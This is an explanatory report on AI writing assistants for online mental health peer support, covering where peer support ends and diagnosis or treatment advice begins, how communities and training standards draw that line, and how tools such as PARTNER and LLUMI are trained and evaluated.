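# AI assistance in online mental health peer support: limits on diagnosis, treatment advice and crisis handling

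## What is online mental health peer support, and how can AI assist it?

Peer support is non-clinical help that people with lived experience of mental health problems give one another. *Young adults’ experiences of using a young person’s mental health peer support* (Cliffe, Linton and colleagues, 2024) traces its modern form to communities that mental health services had treated badly. Online, it happens on Reddit forums such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, in apps such as TalkLife and the British app Tellmi, and on volunteer chat services such as 7 Cups. Someone who is lonely or anxious (the support seeker) writes about it, and a stranger who may have been through something similar (the peer supporter) writes back.

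Peer support aims to offer empathy and shared understanding rather than diagnosis or treatment, according to *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025). Part of its value is that peers choose to reply. One Tellmi user told Cliffe and colleagues that a kind answer from a peer feels different from a professional's because "they wanted to do that for you".

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can now write plausible replies to such posts. A seeker can ask a chatbot instead of peers, or a peer supporter can use the same technology to write a better answer. In the second case, the AI is an assistant to the person replying, who decides what to send.

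### Forums, live chats and who replies

Forums are asynchronous, so a seeker posts and comes back later to check for replies. The replies appear in a thread below the post, where other members can read them and add to them for months. TalkLife works much like this, with one-click reactions such as hugs alongside the comments. In a live volunteer chat, one seeker and one volunteer type to each other in private, and the seeker can interpret even a few minutes of silence as a response.

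Replies come much faster in chats than on forums. Li (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Peer Support in Forum-based and Chat-based Mental Health*, cites an average wait of 23.5 hours for a reply on university forums, whereas nearly 60% of messages in WhatsApp groups got a reply within one minute. Li then compared 182,778 messages from 40 Chinese mental health communities, half of them forums and half group chats. The forums had more informational and emotional support, while the chats had more companionship. The companionship result may not hold for one-to-one volunteer services, since the study looked at group chats. Reply speed matters for any writing tool because a forum member can spend twenty minutes on a three-sentence reply, while a chat volunteer has someone waiting. On a forum, other members may also notice a bad reply and correct it.

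On most forums, anyone with an account can answer. The unlicensed volunteers on 7 Cups get 30 to 60 minutes of training and sit an exam, according to *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (Shah et al., 2022). *Helping the Helper* (Hsu, Shah and colleagues, 2023) reports that 7 Cups had over 429,000 volunteers as of July 2024, supporting more than a million people a month. It adds that most online groups offer very short training or none. Some services require much more training, such as SAHAR, an Israeli crisis service that trains its online counsellors in person for weeks.

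Sim and Choo (2026), in *I'm Not Able to Be There for You*, interviewed 20 trained supporters in Singapore and found that even they often relied on personal judgement rather than a protocol when deciding whether to bring in someone else.

### Why people who want to help stay silent

Many members read far more than they write, though some of them would like to reply. The 11 young Tellmi users whom Cliffe and colleagues interviewed felt they owed the community replies but were afraid of making someone worse. One said of posts about sexual abuse, "I prefer not to say anything", but felt bad on seeing that nobody else had replied. Others worried that they had no training or had misjudged what the poster was going through.

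Getting no reply or a poor one can hurt. One user compared getting no answer to "a bit of a slap in the face". Another posted about feeling like a burden and got a reply that was probably well meant but read as agreement.

Much of the difficulty in offering peer support is finding the words. *Exploring the Effects of AI-assisted Emotional Support Processes in Online Mental Health* (2022) notes that supporters often struggle to turn empathetic thoughts into text. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people about an experimental writing tool of the same name. Eight described themselves mainly as observers and said they stayed silent because they were uncomfortable writing supportive replies. The two accounts are consistent, but neither set of interviews shows how common the problem is, and people who volunteer to try an AI writing tool are probably more open to one than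 most members.

A language model is good at finding words, so it might help supporters phrase their replies. It may be less useful to a supporter who has misread the situation, since better wording may only make the misreading more convincing.

### From coaching to a full draft

Designers were already trying to guide peer supporters before language models could write usable replies. In *Suddenly, we got to become therapists for each other* (2018), O'Leary, Schueller and colleagues paired 40 people for eight text chats over two weeks. Half followed fixed prompts, such as naming a worry and having the partner reflect it back, and half chatted freely. Participants found the guided chats "deep" and useful for solving problems, while the free chats felt "smooth" and gave them more of a personal connection. AI assistance involves a similar trade-off, and its size depends on how much of the reply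 the AI writes.

In an invented example, someone posts, "I moved here for work two months ago and I still eat lunch in my car. I feel stupid even writing this." Another member has typed in reply, "Don't feel stupid! Just go into the break room and say hi." The table is ordered from the least AI writing to the most.

| Form of assistance | What the AI contributes | What the supporter still does |
|---|---|---|
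| Practice and coaching | Plays a lonely newcomer in a rehearsal, then points out that the trainee went straight to advice | Writes every reply |
| Check of a finished reply | Comments that the reply gives an instruction before it responds to the embarrassment | Decides whether to rewrite, and finds the words |
| Local revision | Proposes "It doesn't sound stupid to me" in place of "Don't feel stupid!" | Accepts or rejects that one change |
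| Suggested phrases | Offers a few lines to choose from, such as "What are lunchtimes like for you?" | Picks one, changes it, builds a reply around it |
| Full draft | Writes "Eating alone every day sounds lonely, and two months isn't long in a new place. Is there anyone at work you feel at ease with?" | Edits the draft, or posts it as it stands |

Coaching, in the broad sense, covers the first two rows, where the supporter learns something but the AI writes none of the reply. Revision starts from the supporter's own text, while drafting starts from text the AI wrote. Suggested phrases fall between them because the supporter assembles the reply from parts someone else wrote.

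Real tools mix these forms. Hsu and colleagues built CARE, a training system in which 7 Cups volunteers practise on simulated chats and see up to three ready-made replies at a time. As a protection, the researchers designed it so that no real seeker receives these replies. Sim and colleagues had supporters talk to a simulated distressed client running on OpenAI's GPT-4o while suggestions appeared beneath the chat. Some drew on motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people talk through mixed feelings about change. HAILEY, an earlier tool, proposes edits that make a supporter's own reply more empathetic, and PeerPen offers both revisions and full drafts. A check that comments on a reply without rewriting it is so far only a proposal by Kim and colleagues, who did not test one.

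An AI draft has no personal experience to share, which is easy to miss in the lunch example. A member who once spent months eating in a parked car can say so, and that may be the most useful sentence in the reply. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025) found that the AI gave standardised guidance, while community members tended to advise by describing what had happened to them. A draft can leave room for personal experience, but the supporter has to add it.

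Pre-written messages can cause problems even without AI. Shout, a British text support service that does not use AI to hold its conversations, gives its volunteers example messages for when they are stuck. Shout's *Case study 2* reports that the more closely volunteers followed these examples, the more likely texters were to call the conversation unhelpful or robotic. Texters also said they could spot the pre-written messages. The wording may not be the whole cause, since volunteers may use the examples when a conversation is already going badly.

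### How an assistant differs from a chatbot

Many people in distress turn directly to a chatbot. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) analysed 5,126 Reddit posts from 47 mental health communities about using AI for emotional support or therapy. These users chose to open the chatbot, knew they were writing to software, saw everything it wrote, and could correct any misunderstanding.

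When an AI assistant helps write a reply, the supporter sees the AI's text first and chooses what to keep. The seeker sees only the final reply and may not know that AI was involved. Kim and colleagues point out that the supporter gains time and confidence, while the seeker, who usually had no say in the matter, may get a reply with less human attention behind it. The Social Science Research Council similarly argues that, in crisis services, AI editing without consent and transparency can leave people feeling disrespected.

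If an AI-assisted reply is wrong, the seeker bears the consequences and the supporter is held responsible. Sim and Choo describe this as a misalignment, in which AI shapes the exchange without being accountable and the supporter is left to catch its errors. A supporter who used the tool because they were unsure what to say may not be well placed to catch them.

Only some research on chatbots applies to assistants. A model that tends to name disorders or overlook signs of danger when it answers a seeker directly may well do the same in a draft, and the draft may reach the seeker unchanged. Findings about people growing dependent on a chatbot over long conversations are much less relevant, since the seeker is not conversing with the assistant.

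### AI replies without an assistant

Users may post AI replies even on a platform that chooses not to build an assistant. On the National Autistic Society's forum, which is for autistic people and not specifically for people with mental health problems, members noticed kind, fluent answers that seemed to come from a chatbot. In a thread called *AI replies*, one member objected that such a reply had directed someone to a helpline that did not exist. The same member acknowledged that some posters had found these replies helpful and had thanked the person who pasted them.

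The National Autistic Society asks members of its online community not to use AI to simulate personal experience, generate advice or respond to people in distress (*Use of AI on the online community*). They may use it for structure or wording if they say so. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) examined more than 300,000 Reddit communities and found that the number with rules about AI had more than doubled in a year, though such rules were less common in communities for social support.

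It is hard to say how much AI-generated content appears in online peer support. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, describe supporters in online health communities sharing such content, sometimes without disclosing it. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), however, found that machine-written comments had risen no faster in information-seeking subreddits than in comparison ones. The study compared two kinds of community, so it doesn't show what share of replies on, say, r/depression comes from a model.

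A supporter can easily paste a seeker's post into a general chatbot, but this sends whatever the seeker confided to a company outside the community. A built-in assistant gives the platform a chance to control where the text goes and what the AI may write, though supporters might still use general chatbots.

### Suicidal thoughts, crisis and two limits

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passing wish to a plan. Someone is in crisis when they may soon seriously harm themselves or others. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. A member who writes that they have wished for years not to wake up may be in no immediate danger and want to talk to someone who knows the feeling, while another may be close to hurting someone else and never mention suicide.

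An AI assistant that confuses ordinary sadness with a crisis can do harm either way. If it responds to every mention of suicide with a crisis referral (pointing the person to a helpline, an emergency service or other human crisis help), people who came to a forum like r/SuicideWatch to be heard may find only a list of phone numbers. If it treats all such posts as ordinary sadness, it may help a supporter write a warm, thoughtful reply to someone who needs urgent help. Peer communities can seldom provide that help themselves. For example, Mind, the mental health charity, tells visitors to its peer community that it cannot offer one-to-one or emergency support there.

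Two limits on assistants follow from what peer support is. One is that they should not give clinical advice, which means naming a disorder the seeker may have or recommending a treatment, medicine or therapy technique for it. A reply telling the person in the parked car that they have social anxiety disorder and should try exposure exercises would do both. Some communities already have a similar rule for people. In a thread titled *Rule 13*, the autism forum's moderators encourage peer support but tell members not to give medical advice. An assistant makes the limit harder to keep because it can make an untrained member's guess sound like a clinician's advice.

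The other limit is that a possible crisis needs different handling from an ordinary post, and may need something other than better wording. One supporter whom Sim and Choo interviewed thought AI might help with distress up to about three on a scale of one to ten. Beyond that, the supporter said, people will "see the letters but won't be reading".

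## Where does peer support end and diagnosis or treatment advice begin?

Replies to posts can contain two forms of clinical advice, diagnosis and treatment advice. A diagnosis is any statement about whether the seeker has a particular disorder. Treatment advice is any recommendation to start, stop or change a medicine, therapy or therapy technique for a disorder or its symptoms.

A reply can be diagnosis or treatment advice even if it is worded tentatively. Asking "Could this be bipolar?" gives the seeker the same idea as saying "this is bipolar". Ruling a disorder out also counts as diagnosis. Someone who replies "that's not depression, everyone gets tired in winter" is making a judgement that a doctor would need an appointment to make, and may talk the seeker out of booking one.

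A supporter can say "you sound anxious" because it describes a mood, whereas "you have an anxiety disorder" is a diagnosis. A supporter can also mention a diagnosis that the seeker has reported, because a clinician has already made it. Repeating a seeker's own guess is riskier. If someone writes "I think I'm bipolar", a reply that begins "living with bipolar is hard" implies that the supporter agrees.

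Several other kinds of sentence sit close to clinical advice:

- Validation tells the seeker that their feelings make sense.
- A shared experience reports what happened to the writer.
- General information is true or false whoever reads it, such as how to register with a doctor.
- A coping idea is an everyday suggestion that a friend could make without training.
- Encouragement to see a professional leaves the clinical question to someone who can examine it.

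One way to tell peer support from diagnosis is to ask what would make a statement wrong. An account of personal experience is wrong only if the writer is lying or misremembering, and anyone can check general information by looking it up. A diagnosis is wrong if the person seeking support doesn't have the disorder, which nobody in the thread can check.

Real replies mix these kinds. "Sertraline helped me, so ask your doctor for it" starts as experience and ends as treatment advice (sertraline is a common antidepressant). "Sertraline helped me" alone also works as a recommendation if the seeker has just asked "what should I take?", even though it is phrased as experience.

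### What communities let members write

Mind's *Full community guidelines* for Side by Side, the charity's online peer community, draw this line most clearly. Members may describe their own experience of medication or diagnosis and may suggest that someone see a doctor. They must not suggest a treatment or a possible diagnosis to anyone else, even if they are qualified to do so. The rule probably includes qualified members because even a psychiatrist reading a post hasn't assessed the person who wrote it.

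Mind also objects to opinions stated as facts. A member may write "I feel that my doctor doesn't care about me" but not that all doctors are uncaring. When moderators find a claim like the second, they edit it to read as a personal view, then message the member privately. They read every post on the community's wall, but only after publication and with one moderator on duty at a time. An AI revision tool could make a similar edit before the reply goes up.

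Some communities go further and discourage advice of any kind. The peer support platform ShareWell has a *No-Advice Rule*, under which advice includes telling someone what they should do, giving step-by-step guidance or presenting an opinion as the best solution. Members can write "what helped me was…" instead. ShareWell reasons that what worked for one person may be unsafe or unhelpful for another. The rule explicitly allows members to gently encourage someone to seek professional or crisis support, which it does not count as advice. Mayo Clinic's *Community Guidelines* for its patient forum, Connect, similarly invite members to share experiences without telling others what to do.

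HealthyGamer, a mental health community for gamers, has a narrower rule on its Discord server. Members should not try to diagnose others, treat their medical conditions or provide therapy.

These four communities all ban clinical advice but differ on everyday advice. "Just go into the break room and say hi", the reply to the person eating lunch in their car, would be acceptable on Side by Side but break ShareWell's rule. An assistant could use the same ban on clinical advice in all four, but would have to follow each community's custom on everyday suggestions.

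### What training standards ask of peer workers

Paid peer workers, who often work alongside clinicians, have more detailed standards. In the United States, a consortium led by the International Association of Peer Supporters (iNAPS) drew up the *National Practice Guidelines for Peer Supporters* in 2013, after six focus groups and more than 800 survey responses. The consortium wanted to describe what peers can do, because earlier rules had concentrated on what they can't. The guidelines still include a few prohibitions: peer supporters do not diagnose, prescribe or recommend medicines, or monitor their use, and they "do not evaluate or assess others".

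The revised version, iNAPS's *National Practice Guidelines for Peer Specialists and Supervisors*, keeps these limits and also states that peers should tell people about their options. A peer worker can tell someone about a clinic, a support group and a housing service, then leave the choice to that person. An Illinois statute similarly defines peer support as help without clinical intervention.

iNAPS has a name for what happens when the boundary slips. "Peer drift" is the tendency of peer workers in clinical teams to pick up clinicians' language and habits until their work resembles a clinician's. It happened without AI, through daily contact with colleagues. An assistant that leans towards clinical wording could have the same effect on volunteers who have never worked with a clinician.

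The World Health Organization's guidance *One-to-one peer support by and for people with lived experience* shows why the wording matters through an account by Shery Mead, who developed a well-known model of peer support. As an intern at a domestic violence programme, Mead met a woman whom other workers had called a courageous survivor and then sent to a mental health programme. The next day the woman said she had a serious mental illness. Mead was troubled that the woman had gone from talking about what had happened to her to talking about what was wrong with her. The diagnosis may have been correct, and Mead acknowledges that a diagnosis can bring relief, but it had changed how the woman saw herself within a day.

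WHO asks peer supporters to avoid pathologizing language, which treats distress as a symptom of illness, and to share experience "without giving unsolicited advice". The word "unsolicited" leaves room to answer a person who asks. WHO also calls it a misconception that peers should never discuss suicide or medication, explaining that their own experience puts them in a good position to talk about both. WHO wrote this guidance for in-person support, but if it also applies online, an assistant that blocked every mention of a drug would be stricter than WHO thinks peers should be.

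*National Model Standards for Peer Support Certification* (Awadalla, del Vecchio and colleagues, 2023), written for the US government's mental health agency, recommends 40 to 60 hours of training. The topics include the scope of the peer role, ethics, and understanding and identifying mental health conditions. Certified peers learn to recognise a disorder but are still expected not to diagnose one. Most online supporters have had far less training or none, so an assistant may be working with someone who has never heard of the distinction between recognising and diagnosing.

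### Eight sentences, from a peer and from an AI

The table applies the definitions to eight invented sentences. The peer column follows Mind's rules except where noted. The AI column is a judgement about what an assistant should include in a draft when the supporter has not raised the subject.

| Sentence in a reply | Kind of sentence | Acceptable from a peer? | Acceptable from an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
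| "That sounds exhausting." | Validation | Yes | Yes, if it fits the post |
| "Sertraline helped me." | Shared experience | Yes, if true | No |
| "Antidepressants often take a few weeks to work." | General information | Usually | Only from material the community has checked |
| "Could you eat outside one day this week?" | Coping idea | Yes, except where the community bars all advice | Yes, under the same exception |
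| "Try this breathing exercise." | Coping idea or therapy technique | Depends on the purpose and the community | No |
| "It might help to talk to a doctor about this." | Encouragement to see a professional | Yes | Yes |
| "You have ADHD." | Diagnosis | No | No |
| "Stop taking your tablets." | Treatment advice | No | No |

Whether the sentence about sertraline is acceptable depends on who writes it. From someone who took the drug, it is an honest report, and the seeker can ask what it was like. In an AI draft, it is false unless the supporter using the draft happens to have had that experience. But an assistant could help revise what a supporter has already written. If the supporter wrote "sertraline saved my life, you need to get on it", the assistant could propose "sertraline made a huge difference for me", which keeps the experience and removes the recommendation.

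Breathing exercises are the hardest case to classify. A friend might suggest slow breathing to someone nervous about an exam, but suggesting it to someone who describes daily panic attacks means recommending a technique for what may be a disorder. It is often hard to tell from a short post which situation applies, so it is safer for the AI not to introduce the exercise. A supporter who has used one can still write about it.

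Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* draws the line elsewhere. It advises against using AI for diagnosis, emotional support, and treatment or medication advice, but accepts it for mindfulness, stress-reduction skills and the kind of guidance one might ask of a friend. By that standard the breathing exercise is fine and "that sounds exhausting" is doubtful, which is nearly the reverse of the table. But the guidance is meant for people who use AI without a human supporter and choose exercises for themselves. When AI assists a peer supporter, the supporter provides the emotional support, and the person being supported receives the exercise.

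Peer supporters and AI tools can both appropriately encourage seekers to see a doctor, but the wording can imply a diagnosis. For example, "Talk to your doctor about your ADHD" implies that the seeker has ADHD. If every AI-drafted reply ends by recommending a professional, seekers may also conclude that their peers want to pass them on to someone else.

### Clinical language in peer-run services

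Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, asked people who give and receive peer support what might go wrong if a language model were involved. They worked with Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, an organisation run by people who have recovered from mental health or substance use problems. Sixteen of its peer specialists (trained supporters on staff) and ten service users took part in separate groups, mostly in small video workshops of about an hour.

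The researchers used comicboarding, a method in which participants discuss unfinished comic strips. The strips showed a peer specialist and a service user with a language model that recommended activities, local services and benefits. Participants discussed what could go well, what could go badly and how to prevent it, but they did not try the recommendation system. Ten of the 16 specialists seldom used generative AI in their peer support work, and none of the service users had used it in peer support. The study therefore records what people with peer support experience expect of such models and does not measure how often the models fail.

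Participants expected vocabulary to be a problem. They said that models fall back on words such as "patient", "compliance" and "treatment", where peers talk about a "service user", "choice" and a "recovery journey". One specialist suggested banning the AI from using the word "patient". None of these clinical words names a disorder or recommends a medicine, so a filter that looked only for clinical advice would miss them. They still change the relationship, since "compliance" implies that someone else gives the instructions. A service user worried about an AI "collecting bits and pieces and putting you in a category". Others feared that a model would treat a person's strategies for surviving poverty or trauma as symptoms.

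One specialist feared that if someone had been misdiagnosed, the AI might go on "using that false diagnosis as the most important thing to find resources". The same specialist did not want systems to direct people to clinical services unless they asked.

In a forum thread, this could start when one member replies that a post sounds like bipolar disorder. Another member asks an assistant to draft a reply, and the assistant, which has the thread as context, writes about coping with mood swings. By the third reply, the seeker has read about bipolar disorder twice and may use the word in their next post. Peng and colleagues did not test whether models behave this way, and only one participant raised the fear, but it is a reason to stop a diagnosis at the first reply.

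However, the workshops do not support a blanket ban on clinical content. Participants proposed a library of prompts written by experienced peers, and one specialist wanted it to include cognitive behavioural therapy, dialectical behaviour therapy, mindfulness and meditation. Some trained peers evidently see therapy techniques as part of their work. But in their plan, a specialist who knows the person would decide whether to use a technique, while an online assistant would be offering it to a stranger based on a post.

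### Why hold an AI to a tighter limit?

The case for a tighter limit rests on four premises, some stronger than others. None of them assumes that AI is bad at medicine. A current model may well be better than an untrained member at guessing a disorder from a description.

Peers can talk about a medicine because they have taken it, and Awadalla and colleagues treat lived experience as an essential part of the peer role. An AI has no lived experience, so when it writes about sertraline, it either invents a memory or makes a recommendation that comes from no actual person. This is a strong reason against AI drafts that mention treatment, but a much weaker one against AI revision, where the experience is the supporter's and the AI changes only the wording.

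An assistant may also see only one post. A clinician would ask how long the problem has lasted, what else is going on and what the person already takes. Peer specialists in New Jersey build rapport first, then work out with the person what they need. A 150-word post holds little of this. But a stranger on the forum sees the same post, so the lack of information is mostly a reason for nobody in the thread to diagnose. The AI has less information about the seeker than a peer does only when the peer is a regular who remembers the seeker's earlier posts. A designer could give the assistant those posts too, with some loss of privacy, but they wouldn't replace an assessment.

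AI wording tends to sound authoritative. Participants in the New Jersey workshops worried that service users would trust a confident system over the peer, or that peers would defer to it against their own knowledge. They also expected the peer to be blamed if the system was wrong. If a member types "idk, my brother was like this and it turned out to be adhd", anyone can see that this is a guess based on one person. If an assistant rewrites this as "what you describe is consistent with ADHD", readers can no longer tell that it is a guess. Asking the model to hedge doesn't solve this, because hedged clinical language still sounds as if it comes from a clinician.

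The last premise is that an assistant repeats the same error across many replies. A member who suggests ADHD too readily affects only the threads they visit, while an assistant with the same tendency affects every thread where someone uses it. If an assistant drafts 10,000 replies a month and suggests a disorder in 1% of them, supporters who delete three-quarters of those suggestions still post 25 a month. Worse, three members using the same assistant on the same post may all make the same guess, which looks to the seeker like independent agreement.

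Scale can also be an advantage for an AI assistant. A developer can correct its habit for all users at once, which no moderator can do with thousands of members. If the assistant made fewer mistakes than peers do, wider use might reduce mistakes overall. But this would be hard to establish, because the person seeking help may never post again and no clinician checks the assistant's guess. An assistant could be wrong for months before anyone noticed a pattern.

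Together, the premises support two stricter limits for the AI than for a peer. The AI should not write accounts of personal experience, and should not bring up medicines or therapy techniques that the supporter has not mentioned. The limit on outright diagnosis is the same for both, because communities with rules like Mind's already forbid everyone from diagnosing.

### Would an assistant without clinical advice be any use?

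People seeking support often want practical help. Kim and colleagues list advice, along with empathy and encouragement, among the things members of these communities give one another. Someone who asks how to tell a manager about their panic attacks needs more than sympathy, and a ban on all advice would fail them. If only clinical advice were banned, an assistant could still help them work out how to ask for a private meeting, how much to disclose and what to say first.

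The participants in New Jersey wanted plenty of help of this sort, such as practising for job interviews, sorting out benefits and finding out which identity documents to take to which office. Such advice can still be wrong. One specialist had asked an AI about a housing authority and received two incorrect web addresses, a street address that did not seem to exist and a dead phone number. Another pointed out that "get 8 hours of sleep" is no use to someone worried about where they will sleep that night. Supporters can deal with these problems by checking practical advice and fitting it to the person, but they can't check a diagnosis.

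Limiting the assistant can still protect people even though peers already give clinical advice. Communities would not need rules against such advice if peers never gave it, and ShareWell expects to handle most cases with a gentle reminder. But experts who reviewed peer replies for Sim and colleagues flagged advice that came too early as a weakness, and an assistant that supplied more of it would make this worse. The limit may protect fewer people if supporters who find the built-in assistant too cautious switch to a general chatbot.

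An assistant that gives no treatment advice can still help supporters answer a post that asks about treatment directly, such as "Has anyone come off sertraline? What was it like?" It could help someone who has come off the drug describe what happened without turning the story into instructions, and it would add nothing clinical of its own. Refusing to help because the post names a drug would let down the supporter with the most to offer. For a supporter who has never taken sertraline, the assistant can offer little beyond a kind sentence and a suggestion to talk to the prescriber before changing anything. That may feel inadequate, but this supporter would have little to say about coming off the drug without the assistant either, and the post may be better left for someone who has done it.

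## How can an assistant be built so that it does not diagnose or recommend treatment?

A developer can limit clinical advice when choosing the assistant's task, training its model, writing its instructions, supplying it with facts and checking its drafts. Limits are needed because people seeking support often ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful tends to answer.

### A narrow task

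An assistant that writes less has fewer chances to make a diagnosis. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, built an early example called PARTNER. It edits TalkLife members' replies one sentence at a time to make them more empathetic, rather than writing replies itself. HAILEY builds on PARTNER.

At each step, PARTNER's model (a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019) takes in the seeker's post and two neighbouring sentences of the reply. It has six options: insert a sentence in one of three places, replace either sentence, or stop. If it doesn't stop, it writes the new sentence. In training, the model tried out edits and received a score for each one. The score combined four rewards:

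- a rise in expressed empathy, as estimated by a separate classifier that was right about 80% of the time
- fluent English
- coherence with the rest of the reply
- relevance to this particular post, so that the model does not write "I understand how you feel" under everything

PARTNER raised the empathy score by 1.64 points on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.21 for the best alternative. Clinical psychology students still preferred rewrites by people trained in therapy 80 to 90% of the time.

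None of the four rewards penalised clinical advice. In Sharma and colleagues' example of the task, a seeker writes "I can't deal with this part of my bipolar", and the improved reply begins "Being Manic is no fun." The seeker never mentioned mania, and "this part" may have meant depression, which bipolar disorder also involves. So even a short, warm edit can contain a clinical guess. The relevance reward might encourage such guesses, because it favours replies that are easy to match to their post, and naming a symptom makes the match easier.

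### Training data

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained two small models that a community could run on its own computers, so that posts would not have to go to an outside company. One model drafts replies and the other revises them. PeerPen uses these models.

The researchers started from Mistral-7B, an open model, and collected more than 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch. For the drafting model, they kept up to three of the highest-scoring comments on each post, each with a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of at least 2. This left 42,503 examples, which they used to train the model to write similar replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

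Learning from peers should steer a model away from words such as "patient" and "compliance", but it didn't make LLUMI sound much like a peer. On a formality scale from 0 to 1, the final drafting model scored 0.98, while the community's own replies scored 0.53. Preference training may be partly responsible for the higher score, since it took place after fine-tuning and before this measurement.

Peers also recommend medicines and guess at disorders, and a model that imitates them can learn to do both, as well as to invent memories such as "I've been on sertraline for two years". Selecting replies by upvotes does not reliably exclude such content. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists reply to strangers. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing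 who had written it. They objected to clinical advice in 17% of their ratings of the therapists' top-voted answers, compared with 7% for GPT-4, 8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 14% for Llama 3.3. Highly voted answers can therefore still contain clinical advice, though the study can't show whether voters favour it because it left out answers with few votes.

A developer could remove replies that diagnose or recommend treatment before training the assistant, but a simple word filter would do this badly. A filter for drug names would delete "ask your prescriber before you change your sertraline" and keep "you should get on what I'm on".

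LLUMI's revision model instead learned to imitate rewrites by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that revised real comments to be more supportive. The revision model could therefore have picked up any tendency of GPT-5-nano to diagnose or recommend treatment. Its task is also much broader than PARTNER's. In one comparison, the original comments averaged 33 words and the revisions 112, which leaves plenty of room to add advice. Participants preferred the revision 82% of the time, but rated its consistency with the original's content 2.9 out of 5 on average.

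### Preference training

In fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of good replies. Preference training uses pairs of replies and trains the model to favour the better one. If replies that give clinical advice are marked as the worse ones, the model will give less of it.

Kim and colleagues collected preference pairs in two rounds. In the first, they used votes to pair comments from the top 2% by score with comments from the bottom 15% in the same thread, requiring a gap of at least 15 points. They added pairs in which a popular human comment counted as better than a reply from the fine-tuned model, for a total of 4,390 pairs. In the second round, paid participants from the survey site Prolific rated replies from 1 to 5 on readability, empathy, connection, actionability and safety. The researchers compared replies to the same post and treated the one with the higher average across the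 five ratings as preferred, which gave 675 pairs.

Both rounds used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

$$
L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]
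$$

- $x$ is the seeker's post together with the instructions, $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ is the rejected one.
- $D$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, which training changes.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to reply $y$ after post $x$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before the round began.
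- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. A smaller value lets it move further away.

When training starts, the model and its copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training then makes the preferred reply 20 times as likely as before and the rejected reply one-twentieth as likely, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.55 with LLUMI's $\beta$ of 0.05. LLUMI also adds a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred reply.

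The formula does not account for why raters prefer a reply, so if they like one because it suggests a therapy technique, training makes similar suggestions more likely.

The first survey compared the community's replies with those of GPT-5-nano and of LLUMI after the vote-based round. These are the average ratings out of 5:

| Quality | Community | GPT-5-nano | LLUMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.50 |
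| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| Connection | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Actionability | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |

In a second survey, which used different posts, the final drafting model scored 4.06 for connection, 4.24 for actionability and 4.49 for safety. GPT-5-nano scored 3.97, 4.32 and 4.59, and the community's replies scored 1.94, 1.80 and 2.95.

These are good ratings for a small model, but the method can favour replies that recommend treatment. Raters gave higher scores for actionability, meaning that a reply "offers practical and actionable guidance", and they judged safety without clinical training. For example, a kind reply that asks a question of the person who eats lunch in their car might score 2 for actionability, 5 for safety and 4 on the other three criteria, an average of 3.8. If a second reply added "try exposure exercises, they work well for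 social anxiety", its actionability might rise to 5 and its safety fall only to 4. It would then average 4.2 and become the preferred reply.

The ratings suggest that this could have happened. The community's replies trailed the AI replies most on actionability, so actionability probably decided many of the 675 pairs. Between the two surveys, LLUMI's shortfall against GPT-5-nano shrank from 0.35 to 0.08 on actionability and grew from 0.05 to 0.10 on safety. However, the safety change is small enough to be chance, and advice can be actionable without being clinical.

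Kim and colleagues report one relevant test, in which they ran the drafting model on the 100 CounselBench questions and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. GPT-4.1 scored 10% of LLUMI's answers as containing unsolicited medical advice. For comparison, they list 1% for GPT-4, 5% for Gemini and 1% for Llama. They discuss LLUMI's empathy and overall quality on this test but not its rate of unsolicited advice.

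The comparison is shaky because the other models' figures match those that a different judge, GPT-4, produced for CounselBench. There is also no score from before preference training, so the test can't show whether the ratings caused the problem. A better design would have clinicians screen the replies first, so that a reply containing clinical advice could never be preferred, however warm or useful it seemed.

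### Written instructions

Every assistant has a prompt, written instructions that the model receives with each post. The prompt is very easy to change, so it is the obvious place for a ban on clinical advice. But the prompts printed in the LLUMI paper contain no such ban. The revision prompt has instructions to avoid "therapist-like" language and not to suggest crisis lines, but it invites "gentle advice". It also has an instruction to "maintain or enhance any useful information from the original comment". If a supporter has written "you need to get on sertraline", a model that follows this instruction might make the recommendation more persuasive.

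A useful prompt would ban diagnoses, including hedged ones, and any mention of a medicine or therapy technique that the supporter hasn't raised. This should prevent most obvious violations, but a model can still imply a diagnosis without naming one, for example by writing "what you describe has a name, and it's very treatable".

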